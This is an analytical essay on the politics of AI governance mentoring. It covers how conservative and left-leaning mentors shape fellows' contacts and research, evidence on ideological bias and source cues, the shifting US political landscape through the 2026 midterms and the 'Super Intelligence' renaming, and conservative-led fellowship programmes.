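In a hypothetical example, a fellow wants to spend ten weeks on independent audits of AI developers, in which an outside organisation checks a company's safety claims. One possible mentor cares most about catastrophic risk. The other is a conservative who trusts markets and dislikes new agencies.

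| | Mentor focused on catastrophic risk | Market-minded conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could an auditor spot a dangerous model before the company releases it? | Would audits make AI safer at a price that small companies can pay? |
| Evidence | Tests of dangerous capabilities, AI incidents, safety inspections in nuclear power and aviation | Compliance costs, insurance claims, the record of financial auditors and private product testing |
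| Vocabulary | Catastrophic risk, loss of control, safeguards | Competition, liability, innovation, regulatory capture |
| Readers | Government AI institutes, safety teams at AI companies, other researchers | Republican committee staff, White House officials, business groups |

Suppose the fellow's first draft recommends that every developer of a powerful model pass an independent audit before release. The mentor focused on catastrophe might ask whether the audit should happen earlier, since a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. This mentor would also want the fellow to specify which test results should stop a release.

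The conservative would more likely ask who approves the auditors. If the largest companies help write the standards, the result could be rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet, which is a form of regulatory capture. The conservative might suggest that insurers demand audits, so that no new agency is needed. The conservative might also change "AI" to "Super Intelligence" if the memo were going to the Trump administration.

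Both sets of questions are good, and the two memos could end with much the same recommendation. Several real mentors already work on auditing. MATS's governance track includes auditing standards, and MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists independent auditing among the projects offered by Samuel Hammond, a mentor at a centre-right think tank. Profession also explains part of the difference between the two sets of questions, since a left-leaning economist would ask about costs too.

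Still, a fellow who had worked with only one of these mentors would probably be unprepared for the other's questions in a job interview. They would also have written for one set of readers and would know few people in the other.

### The arithmetic of contacts

If a share *p* of mentors is conservative and a newcomer gets to know three mentors at random, the chance that at least one is conservative is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. If 2 percent of mentors are conservative, which is close to the share in AE Studio's surveys, the chance is about 6 percent. At 30 percent, it is about 66 percent. The chance passes 50 percent when roughly 21 percent of mentors are conservative.

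Mentoring ties are rarely random. Homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people, makes left-leaning newcomers less likely to have a conservative mentor and conservative newcomers more likely to have one. Suppose, for example, that a left-leaning newcomer is half as likely to end up with any given conservative mentor as with any other mentor, and that a conservative newcomer is twice as likely.

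| Share of mentors who are conservative | Random ties | Left-leaning newcomer | Conservative newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 27% | 15% | 45% |
| 30% | 66% | 44% | 84% |

The halving and doubling are assumptions, but the pattern would be similar with other numbers. Recruiting more conservative mentors helps everyone, but newcomers who start with the fewest conservative contacts benefit least.

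Newcomers are less likely to meet a conservative mentor when conservative mentors are grouped together. If conservatives made up 30 percent of mentors but all worked in their own programmes, and each newcomer met three mentors from a single programme, only 30 percent of newcomers could expect to meet any conservatives, and all three of their mentors would be conservative. A programme for conservatives therefore adds fewer contacts across party lines than existing programmes would by taking on the same mentors.

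Introductions could make up some of the difference. If three mentors each introduced the newcomer to five people, and each person had a 2 percent chance of being conservative, the newcomer would have about a 26 percent chance of meeting at least one conservative. This estimate is again too high, because mentors' friends tend to share the mentors' politics.

There is evidence from the American courts on how far senior people choose juniors like themselves. In *The Political Ideology of Law Clerks*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2016) estimated the politics of 8,331 federal law clerks from their political donations. Clerks are mostly recent law graduates who spend a year or two helping a judge with research and drafting. The politics of the clerks in the study correlated strongly with those of the judges who hired them. But many clerks for Republican appointees were left of centre, because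 clerks as a group lean left.

AI governance would probably be similar. A conservative mentor who joined MATS would attract some conservative applicants but would still have plenty of left-leaning fellows. This helps if the aim is to give left-leaning fellows contacts on the right.

### Do politics change what researchers find?

Contacts mostly affect careers. If politics also affected research findings, a politically lopsided network could mislead its members. The most direct test of whether politics affects findings has led to a bitter dispute.

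Breznau and two colleagues had earlier recruited 158 researchers in 71 teams and asked them all to use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis began, the researchers stated whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

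Borjas and Breznau later compared these results with the researchers' opinions on immigration. Nine teams were against immigration and 31 were for it. Immigration significantly reduced support for social programmes in 11.9 percent of the models from anti-immigration teams and 2.8 percent of those from pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, they traced 68 percent of the average gap between the two groups to combinations of five design choices, including which countries to cover and whether to count all immigrants or only the yearly flow.

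A newcomer would naturally ask a mentor about choices like these. The pattern also held when Borjas and Breznau classified each team by the opinions of its most skilled statistician. That could mean that senior researchers steered the work, but team members may have agreed from the start.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that Borjas and Breznau's result depends on an error. The way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines effectively removed 80 data points from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with them, they also tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81.

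Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that their conclusions stood. They had run 883 versions of the analysis themselves and found an effect in 88 percent, using a fairly lenient significance threshold. Each side evidently varied the analysis in ways that favoured its own answer, which is roughly the problem the original paper was meant to study.

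The critics' case seems stronger so far. Before any adjustments, the two camps' average results barely differed. The effect appears only after researchers control for discipline, so it needs a good explanation of why discipline hid it. Borjas and Breznau themselves stress that nine teams is a small number and that nobody assigned opinions at random. This experiment is therefore a poor basis for telling a programme that left-leaning mentors will produce left-leaning findings.

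In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) identified the politics of 2,471 economists from their campaign donations and the petitions they had signed. They trained an algorithm to predict an economist's politics from the phrases in their papers. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist, the best version could tell which was which about 72 percent of the time. "Rent seeking" and "public choice" were associated with right-leaning economists, and "child care" and "minimum wage" with left-leaning ones. This suggests that the vocabulary of the two invented mentors would reveal their politics even in a technical paper.

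Jelveh and colleagues next looked at 237 published estimates of quantities that matter for policy, such as how much a higher minimum wage affects employment. Authors the algorithm placed further right tended to report estimates that supported more conservative policies. For quantities with no clear bearing on policy, there was almost no correlation.

Taxes show how much this could matter. A standard formula gives the best top tax rate as 1 / (1 + 1.5*e*), where *e* measures how strongly the taxable income of top earners responds to taxes. Going from the most left-wing to the most right-wing authors in this literature would raise the estimate of *e* by about 0.24, which would lower the recommended rate from 77 to 60 percent. A staffer who had read only one camp's papers could give a senator quite different advice from a staffer who had read only the other's.

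But the correlation does not show that politics caused the findings, as Jelveh and colleagues acknowledge. Economists might change their politics because of what they find. When Jelveh and colleagues used only the 46 estimates from authors whose politics they knew from donations and petitions, the correlation was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

They also found that predictions of an economist's politics from the first half of their publications closely matched those from the second half, so economists' politics seem to change little once they start to publish. Economists also sort themselves into fields by politics, with those in finance further to the right and those in labour economics further to the left. A student who picks a supervisor in labour economics may well have leaned left already.

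### Judges and their clerks

Law clerks are a closer parallel to fellows because they work for one senior person for about a year. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) studies influence in both directions between clerks and judges.

Bonica and colleagues first asked whether clerks change how Supreme Court justices vote. Simply comparing clerks' politics with justices' votes would mislead, since a justice who is drifting to the right may also hire more conservative clerks. But justices usually hire clerks a year or two ahead, so a change in the clerks' politics from one term to the next reflects what the justice thought earlier. The study could therefore compare that change with the change in the justice's votes over the same two terms.

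The study covered more than 66,000 justices' votes from 1960 to 2009. On average, a justice voted conservatively about 4 percent more often in the term with their most conservative clerks than in the term with their most liberal ones. In legally significant cases, the difference was 22 percent. This larger difference suggests that clerks persuade their justices, because a justice who merely delegated work would do so mostly in minor cases.

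An earlier study, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, used the party preferences of 532 former clerks and found a much larger effect, about a third as strong as that of the justices' own ideology. Bonica and colleagues think such studies risk mistaking a gradual change in a justice's own views for the influence of clerks.

On this evidence, an able conservative fellow might shift a left-leaning mentor's views on a particular bill, although discussions of mentoring usually assume that influence runs from senior to junior. Recruiting conservative newcomers could therefore have some of the effects that people expect from recruiting conservative mentors.

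To test whether judges influence their clerks' politics, Bonica and colleagues studied clerks who had made political donations both before and after their clerkships. So few Supreme Court clerks had done this that the researchers added clerks from lower federal courts. The clerks' politics afterwards closely matched their politics beforehand, and the study found no evidence that the judge's ideology had affected how they changed. These results call for some caution because people who donate early may hold firmer views than most.

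This is fairly good evidence that a year with a senior person does not usually change a young professional's party politics, and a fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks seems even less likely to. But donations are a crude measure. A clerk could learn from a conservative judge to argue from the exact words of a statute and still donate to Democrats. Similarly, a left-leaning fellow could learn to write for Republican offices without voting differently.

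### Politically mixed teams

People who want conservative mentors often hope that a politically mixed network will produce better work as well as better contacts. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015), in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, made this case for social psychology, which had lost nearly all its conservatives. They argued that shared politics steered researchers away from important but unwelcome topics and led them to misdescribe both liberals and conservatives. They expected a dissenting minority to look for flaws that the majority did not want to find. They attributed the shortage of non-liberals to a mixture of self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination.

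One group of critics accepted that political bias exists in psychology but doubted that adding conservatives would fix it. *Political Bias is Tenacious* (2015) points out that conservative psychologists would be biased too, and that data have settled few of the field's past controversies. It argues that more conservatives would make peer review tougher, but would probably produce theoretical conflict rather than agreement on the truth.

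Most of the 33 published commentaries were supportive, however, according to a summary by Duarte's group for Heterodox Academy, which promotes diversity of viewpoints in universities. Many stressed how hard the field would be to change. In their formal reply, *It may be harder than we thought* (2015), Crawford, Duarte and colleagues conceded this difficulty in the title but kept their main claim.

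The critics' point is weaker for AI governance than for psychology, because a policy memo has to hold up under questions from people who disagree, not settle a theoretical dispute. A memo should do better if its writer has already faced some of those questions while drafting it.

The largest study of politically mixed teams, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017), looked at Wikipedia. It estimated editors' politics from how much text they had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. It then used the spread of these scores to measure how mixed each article's editors were, and a machine-learning model to grade the quality of more than 200,000 articles on politics, social issues and science.

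Articles with more mixed editors had higher quality grades in all three areas. A one-unit rise in the measure of spread multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6 for political articles, 2.06 for social issues, and 1.90 for science. But a full unit is the difference between editors who all agree and editors split evenly between the two extremes, and the spread across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of that size would improve the odds for a political article by about 12 percent, which is useful but modest.

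Mixed teams may have done better because of how their editors discussed the work. On discussion pages, they argued at greater length but with fewer toxic comments. They kept to fewer topics, described them in more varied language, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as its policy of neutrality. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise treats political divisions among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength.

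These editors chose which articles to work on, though, and people who choose to work with opponents may be unusually patient. The estimates of their politics are also rough. When Shi and colleagues surveyed some of the editors, the estimates had a correlation of just 0.35 with the party they supported, based on 28 people. Shi and colleagues also cite research showing that hostile political identities can cause conflict and even make communication counterproductive.

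Wikipedia editors with opposing views work on a shared text under rules that both sides accept. A fellow with one mentor has no such arrangement, whatever the mentor's politics. A programme could come closer to it by giving every draft a second reader whose outlook differs from the mentor's and asking both to comment on the same points. The second reader would spend perhaps two hours per fellow, so even a few conservatives could cover a whole cohort.

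### Selection or influence?

Suppose 80 percent of a mentor's fellows lean left when they finish. If 80 percent of them also leaned left when they applied, the mentor probably did little to change them. If only 50 percent did, some moved left during the fellowship. Surveys that reach people only after they have joined the field cannot be used to distinguish these cases. Programmes need to know which applies to them, because if selection explains the lean, better advertising and different admission criteria would do more to change it than new mentors would.

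A study of AI governance fellows could separate the two in four steps:

1. **Survey all applicants before selection.** The survey would ask about their politics, their views on AI policy, and how many people in Republican and Democratic offices they could call. Each applicant would also write a page of advice on the same bill.
2. **Assign some mentors by lot.** Successful applicants would name several mentors they would be happy to work with, and mentors would name the fellows they would accept. Where a fellow had more than one suitable match, the programme would draw lots.
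3. **Repeat the survey and the writing task.** Fellows would do both at the end of the programme and again one and two years later. The people who scored the writing would not know who had mentored whom.
4. **Follow applicants who just missed a place.** They would give some idea of how fellows would have changed without the programme.

Comparing all applicants with those who got places would measure selection by the programme. Comparing fellows assigned conservative mentors by lot with similar fellows assigned other mentors would measure the mentors' influence. The draw would cover only fellows open to both kinds of mentor, so the result might not apply to people who would refuse to work with a conservative.

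The study would need about 64 fellows in each group, or nearly three full IAPS cohorts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 175 in each group.

The number of conservative mentors matters even more. If 64 fellows shared two conservative mentors, the results would mostly reflect what those two people were like. Ten or more would be much better, but a network in which 2 percent of mentors are conservative would need 500 mentors to have ten. Programmes that already plan to recruit conservatives could build the draw into their matching from the first cohort.

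The evidence from law clerks suggests that fellows' party politics would probably hardly change. Their contacts, and the way they explain a bill to a stranger, seem much easier to change in ten weeks. If the study found that pattern, a second reader and a few well-chosen introductions might achieve most of what programmes hope to get from a conservative mentor.

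## Credibility with both parties since January 2025

A mentor's contacts help a newcomer only while those contacts have some power or can reach people who do. Control of the White House and the Senate switched parties in January 2025, which changed how useful much of what AI governance mentors had to offer was.

### Contacts that lost and gained value

The shift was visible within days of the November 2024 election, when Transformer reported that Chuck Schumer's framework for AI legislation was "dead", that Ted Cruz would chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and that Michael Kratsios was back. Kratsios had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term and went on to run the White House science office. Mentors who had worked under him could now call a senior official, but those who had spent 2023 getting to know Schumer's staff mostly knew people in the minority.

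Experience in the Biden administration probably lost the most credibility. Someone who had spent a year carrying out Biden's executive order on AI now had expertise in a policy that was no longer in force, and some on the right saw the job itself as evidence of partisanship.

Technical work did not offer much protection either. In early 2025 the LessWrong post *If we don’t build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win* expressed fear that the administration was about to fire all "probationary" staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute. Probationary staff are recently hired or promoted, so they included many of the people who knew about AI. The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

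People who knew the tech right benefited most. Fortune (2025) described the launch of Trump's AI Action Plan that July as a victory lap for "accelerationists", led by David Sacks, Kratsios and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. *America's AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" and has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Knowledge of chips, energy and China fitted this agenda well, but knowledge of algorithmic fairness did not.

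Contacts inside AI companies also became more useful. In September 2026 the administration announced an accord with the industry, and Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Mentors who mainly taught newcomers to draft regulations had less to offer an administration that preferred agreements with companies.

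Many people in the field also replaced "safety" with "security" and "risk" with "American leadership". The new vocabulary can make officials more willing to consider a memo, but it does little to protect an organisation they already distrust. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that in late 2025 Anthropic stressed its commitment to "American AI leadership" and its agreement with the administration on key areas of policy. Less than a year later, Trump's allies singled out its chief executive in their campaign against effective altruism.

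Changing the wording may also not be enough to overcome conservatives' distrust. *Endorsement of scientific norms among non-scientists*, a survey paper on attitudes to science, cites research showing that conservatives are less trusting of "impact science", which studies the harm that economic production does to health and the environment. Much AI safety research is similar because it studies the harm a profitable industry might do. A mentor can call a dangerous-capability test a security test, but the test may still lead to a recommendation that a company delay a product.

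The administration's priorities then shifted. The Information reported that powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos alarmed bank executives and intelligence agencies, while voters worried about jobs and electricity prices. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump quietly revived government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that his officials had mocked. People who knew how to test models became useful again, including those who had learned to do so under Biden. The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still combined talk of security and critical infrastructure with an attack on Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

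Contacts close to the president have been valuable, but not for long. Sacks, for example, had left his post by September 2026. Skills, and relationships with long-serving committee staff, seem to have stayed useful for longer.

### Experiments on source cues

A source cue is information about the speaker that listeners use to judge the message. Most of the good experiments on source cues and party concern climate change or Covid-19, and most participants were ordinary citizens.

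In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how people responded to the journal *Nature*'s October 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden. Zhang collected 4,260 responses to an online survey and randomly chose which participants would read about the endorsement. Trump supporters who read about it trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't, and thought it less well informed. They also asked for far fewer of the journal's articles on how well vaccines work when offered them, and trusted scientists in general less.

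Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of those changes were not statistically significant. The endorsement also did little to change anyone's view of the candidates. It therefore reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* for almost no gain, which is a good argument against mentors or programmes endorsing candidates.

*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reports that trust in American scientists fell considerably less than trust in *Nature*. The endorsement's effects were larger among people who had thought the journal unlikely to endorse anyone. If congressional staff react the same way, a mentor loses more trust from a tie that surprises them than from one they already knew about.

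Staffers may well be more forgiving than Zhang's participants. Their job requires them to take information from people they disagree with, and they can ask a second expert to check it. But they work for politicians, who could be embarrassed if an opponent found out where a briefing came from.

Two climate studies support using Republican speakers. In a survey experiment, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) had people read corrections of misinformation about the scientific consensus on climate change, and varied the party of the person giving the correction. Republicans who spoke against their party's apparent interest were the most persuasive, although the size of the effect depended on the reader's own party.

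Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea outside a survey. For a month they ran advertisements aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts, featuring speakers such as Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, and a retired Air Force general. The study had 1,600 participants. The campaign raised by several percentage points Republicans' understanding that climate change is happening, human-caused and harmful.

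Goldberg's study is more realistic, but it compared people inside the campaign's audience with people outside it. The speakers and their arguments were both conservative, so the study cannot separate the speakers' effect from the arguments' effect. AE Studio's briefings to Republicans have the same problem. Benegal and Scruggs isolate the speaker's effect better, but they measured what people said right after reading a short text.

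Climate change also differs from AI because Republicans had a fairly settled position on it, which made a dissenting Republican surprising. Republicans still disagree among themselves about AI. Trump has tried to link the two subjects. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said that people warning about AI were the "very same people" who had warned about global warming (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). If Republican voters accept this comparison, the climate experiments will become a better guide to AI, and Republican speakers will be more valuable.

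Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025) traced the research cited in congressional committee reports and think-tank publications from 1995 to 2021. Committee reports were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research when Democrats controlled the committee, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. The two sides also cited mostly different work, with only about 5 or 6 percent of the papers cited by both. In the researchers' survey of political elites, about 96 percent of Democrats trusted scientists, compared with 64 percent of Republicans.

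This was not an experiment, and committees differ in much more than their attitude to science. But committee staff write those reports, so the results apply more directly to the people fellows hope to work for. These results suggest that a memo that cites many academic papers will usually do better in a Democratic office. For a Republican office, a mentor might suggest cost figures, an example from the member's state, or a call with an engineer.

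Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email 7,355 state legislators messages about AI, varying the content at random. Stories and expert information engaged legislators about equally well, and both did better than a message about the think tank. State legislators often read their own email and have few staff, so a congressional office might respond differently. The result is still encouraging for newcomers, because learning to tell an accurate story is easier than acquiring a reputation.

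None of these studies varied who briefed a congressional office about AI. An organisation with two equally good briefers, one a former Republican staffer and the other a former Democratic one, could do this fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign one of them to each office that had agreed to a meeting, then compare how many offices in each group asked for more help.

### The renaming of AI as Super Intelligence

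Since September 2026, even the name used for AI can serve as a source cue. Trump complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025, and on 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that American documents would say "Super Intelligence", or SI. Officials quickly followed, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* The State Department told diplomats to change their documents, and Kratsios used the new term at the UN the next day.

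On 29 September Trump signed an executive order requiring the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and to "not acknowledge" the old terms. The order sets no deadline and leaves existing documents unchanged, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

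The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence until Congress passes a new one. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people. Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, which under the order's definition would include spam filters.

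Agencies have adopted the term unevenly. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) lists several examples from the first month:

- **Immigration and Customs Enforcement** asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres.
- **The National Institutes of Health** put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms.
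- **The Pentagon** announced a project in the old terms a day after the order.
- **The Federal Trade Commission** wrote "superintelligence" as one word, which is the researchers' spelling and not the president's.

In October the State Department extended the rule to emails, speeches and job titles, but kept the old words in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). By 6 December officials were mostly complying (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But one State Department page still used "AI" four times below a heading about Super Intelligence, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names.

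Scribner (2026) pointed out that the order has no penalty for using the old term. But on 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used it "THE ENEMY!" Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, called the new name a litmus test of loyalty to the president and thought large technology companies had little choice but to go along. Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call.

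Democrats now use the old term to signal their own position. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu of California promised that from January 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near real superintelligence.

Legally, the choice of term is easy. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'* that the order binds only federal agencies. A fellow placed at the Department of Commerce therefore has to follow it in official documents, but a fellow in the Senate does not. The political choice is harder for a mentor who writes for both parties, because "AI" could annoy a White House official and "Super Intelligence" could make a Democratic staffer wonder whose side the writer is on.

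| Reader | What applies | Sensible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency or White House | Trump's order | "Super Intelligence", with "artificial intelligence" in quotations from statutes |
| Republican office in Congress | The member's preference | Whatever the member's latest press release uses |
| Democratic office in Congress | The member's preference | "AI" |
| California state agency | Newsom's order | "Artificial intelligence" |
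| Researchers | Technical usage | "AI", with "superintelligence" only for systems beyond human ability |

Not all Republicans in Congress have dropped the old term. Nathaniel Moran's December 2026 essay for *Transformer* was headlined "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely", though an editor may have written the headline.

Mentors can often avoid the problem by using specific terms such as "large language models", "advanced chips" and "software that acts without supervision", which are clearer than either name and which nobody has declared partisan. A bill can cite the legal definition, which is the same under both names. Specific terms work less well in titles, job applications and the names of organisations. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have "AI" in their names, and the Foundation for American Innovation has a fellowship with the new term in its title.

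Writing two versions of a memo is also reasonable, since good policy writers adapt to their readers, but the versions should differ only in vocabulary and emphasis. A staffer who sees both will distrust them if one calls a risk urgent and the other calls it remote.

### Four ways to stay credible

**Plain technical help** is the safest way to start. The mentor answers the office's questions, explains how something works and admits what nobody knows. Research on social media gives this some support. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, replacing an expert's warning label with a note written by other users raised trust in the fact-check on politically neutral posts by 7.4 percentage points among Biden supporters and 4.2 among Trump supporters. The notes also gave context, so the explanation may account for some of the gain.

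The gain for Trump supporters fell to 2.3 points when the misleading post suited their politics. Explanations are least effective when the listener most wants to disagree. Technical help also tends to follow the office's agenda, so a mentor who only answers questions may never get to raise a danger that nobody in the office has thought of. If the mentor raises it every time, they will start to look like an advocate.

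**Using separate messengers for each party** applies the climate experiments' findings. Former Republican and Democratic staffers each visit their own party's offices, where they can discuss the same bill in familiar terms. This is probably the most persuasive method for a single meeting.

Sending a different messenger to each party is also easy to do badly. If the same donor pays both messengers and neither mentions it, an opponent can present the pair as a trick. The messengers may also contradict each other, with one promising Republicans that there will be no slowdown and the other promising Democrats that there will. A newcomer who trains with only one of them learns half of the argument. Programmes could reduce these problems by having both messengers agree on a page of facts and recommendations, and by letting fellows attend both kinds of meeting.

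Mentors who disclose their funding and ties spare readers an unpleasant surprise later and let them decide how much those connections matter. One sentence is enough, such as "Coefficient Giving paid for my fellowship, and nobody there saw this memo."

Some people will stop reading at that sentence, particularly since the administration's attacks on EA. Silence avoids that loss but risks someone else revealing the tie. If disclosure does damage *d* and exposure does damage *h*, silence is better on average only when the chance of exposure is below *d*/*h*. If exposure is three times as damaging as disclosure, disclosure is better once that chance passes one in three.

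Hostile journalists are likely to find a prominent person's past ties to effective altruism (EA), because they now search grant records, old conference programmes and EA Forum posts, all of which are public. If someone took EA money and later says they hardly know the movement, those journalists can report the evasion as well as the ties. Someone who has really changed their mind can say so and explain why. "I was active in effective altruism until 2022 and left because I disagreed with its politics" is a much stronger answer than a vague denial.

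Disclosure doesn't make a mentor any less dependent on a donor, however, and a long disclosure can distract from the memo. A student who attended two EA dinners ten years ago doesn't need to mention them to a senator. A reasonable test is whether the reader would feel misled if they learned about the tie later.

**Work on issues both parties share** lets a mentor build contacts on both sides. The clearest recent example is the FRONTIER Act, a safety and transparency bill that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in summer 2026. Secrecy is another shared concern. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing new models, and only some of the companies that signed up have seen it. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* quotes objections from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, and reports criticism from Brad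 Carson, whose group wants stronger safeguards.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that some policies would improve safety considerably without hindering innovation much. It wants governments to build institutions, information channels and legal powers now, while avoiding overregulation, so that they can respond well later. This should appeal to cautious people in both parties, though their support may weaken once somebody has to decide when to use the powers.

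Shared issues can disappear quickly. In the summer of 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, announced a deal with Ted Cruz on the measure to penalise states that regulate AI. Less than a day later she had abandoned the deal and the measure was dead, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* That surprise favoured safety advocates, but the next could easily hurt them. The method also leaves out questions on which the parties differ, such as how much to regulate, and a newcomer has to be able to discuss those too.

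Technical help and early disclosure look like the best defaults for a mentor, because they require few resources and cause little trouble if they fail. Separate messengers are more useful to organisations that want to pass a particular bill.

### After the 2026 midterms

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 again changed which political contacts were valuable. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. He expected Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, one that would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved.

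From January, Democrats will chair the committees and hire most of their expert staff. Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they can also investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. A mentor who spent two years getting to know Ted Cruz's committee staff will find that some are looking for work and the rest have less power.

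Moving networks to the right was still worthwhile, though. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any bill. He also controls the federal agencies until January 2029. On Hashim's early count, Democrats would need 4 Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11, along with 29 Republicans in the House. A mentor who knows which Republicans might vote for a testing bill, and what they would want in return, could be more useful in 2027 than in 2025.

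Contacts in the White House are riskier to rely on. Hashim thinks Trump may blame his closest advisers for the defeat and replace some of them. He also thinks Trump might now sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. If both happen, the advisers who matter most could be people few mentors have met.

It is less clear how Democrats will treat people who courted the right. Zhang's experiment tested only an endorsement of a Democrat, so it does not show whether Democrats would punish an endorsement of a Republican as harshly. Ordinary meetings with Republicans should do no harm. A published article that praised Trump's approach and called the technology "Super Intelligence" may need to be explained to Democrats.

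Mentors who stayed on the left may not be well placed either. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) now calls requirements like those in the original FRONTIER Act "table stakes". She is updating the bill to put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model. Several AI governance mentors work on these subjects. But she also writes that people want to know whether they will still have a job in five years, and voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres, nearly always in favour of limits.

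People with these concerns have different contacts and use a different vocabulary. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants researchers to support movements for economic populism and against "tech oligarchy". In mid-November a Democratic political group began an effort to shape the party's AI agenda for 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). A mentor who knows many people at AI safety nonprofits but nobody in a labour union could struggle to help a fellow in this part of the party.

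The mentors in the best position are probably those who added Republican contacts after 2024 and kept their Democratic ones. Getting to know an office well takes about a year, and House elections are held every two years, so a mentor who switches from one party's offices to the other's after each election will spend half the time catching up.

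## Programmes that recruit mentors from the conservative movement

A programme whose mentors know few Republicans can recruit mentors who already have Republican contacts. Only two efforts in AI governance appear to draw on the conservative movement and offer regular mentoring. Both involve the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a centre-right think tank in Washington. FAI runs a fellowship for conservatives, and its chief economist mentors fellows at MATS.

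The Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and the Abundance Institute do not appear to offer anything comparable on AI. The nearest equivalent is at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, whose *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* describes a six-week programme of talks and discussions for congressional staff that looks at AI through a "market-oriented lens". The programme resembles a short course on R Street's research more than mentoring.

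### FAI's fellowship

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) launched the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship in the summer of 2025. FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship Reception* dates the opening party to 13 June, and FAI celebrated the end of the course on 25 July. According to the wiki entry *Foundation for American Innovation*, the blog Astral Codex Ten carried news of the launch. Many effective altruists read that blog, so this conservative fellowship advertised partly through a channel close to effective altruism.

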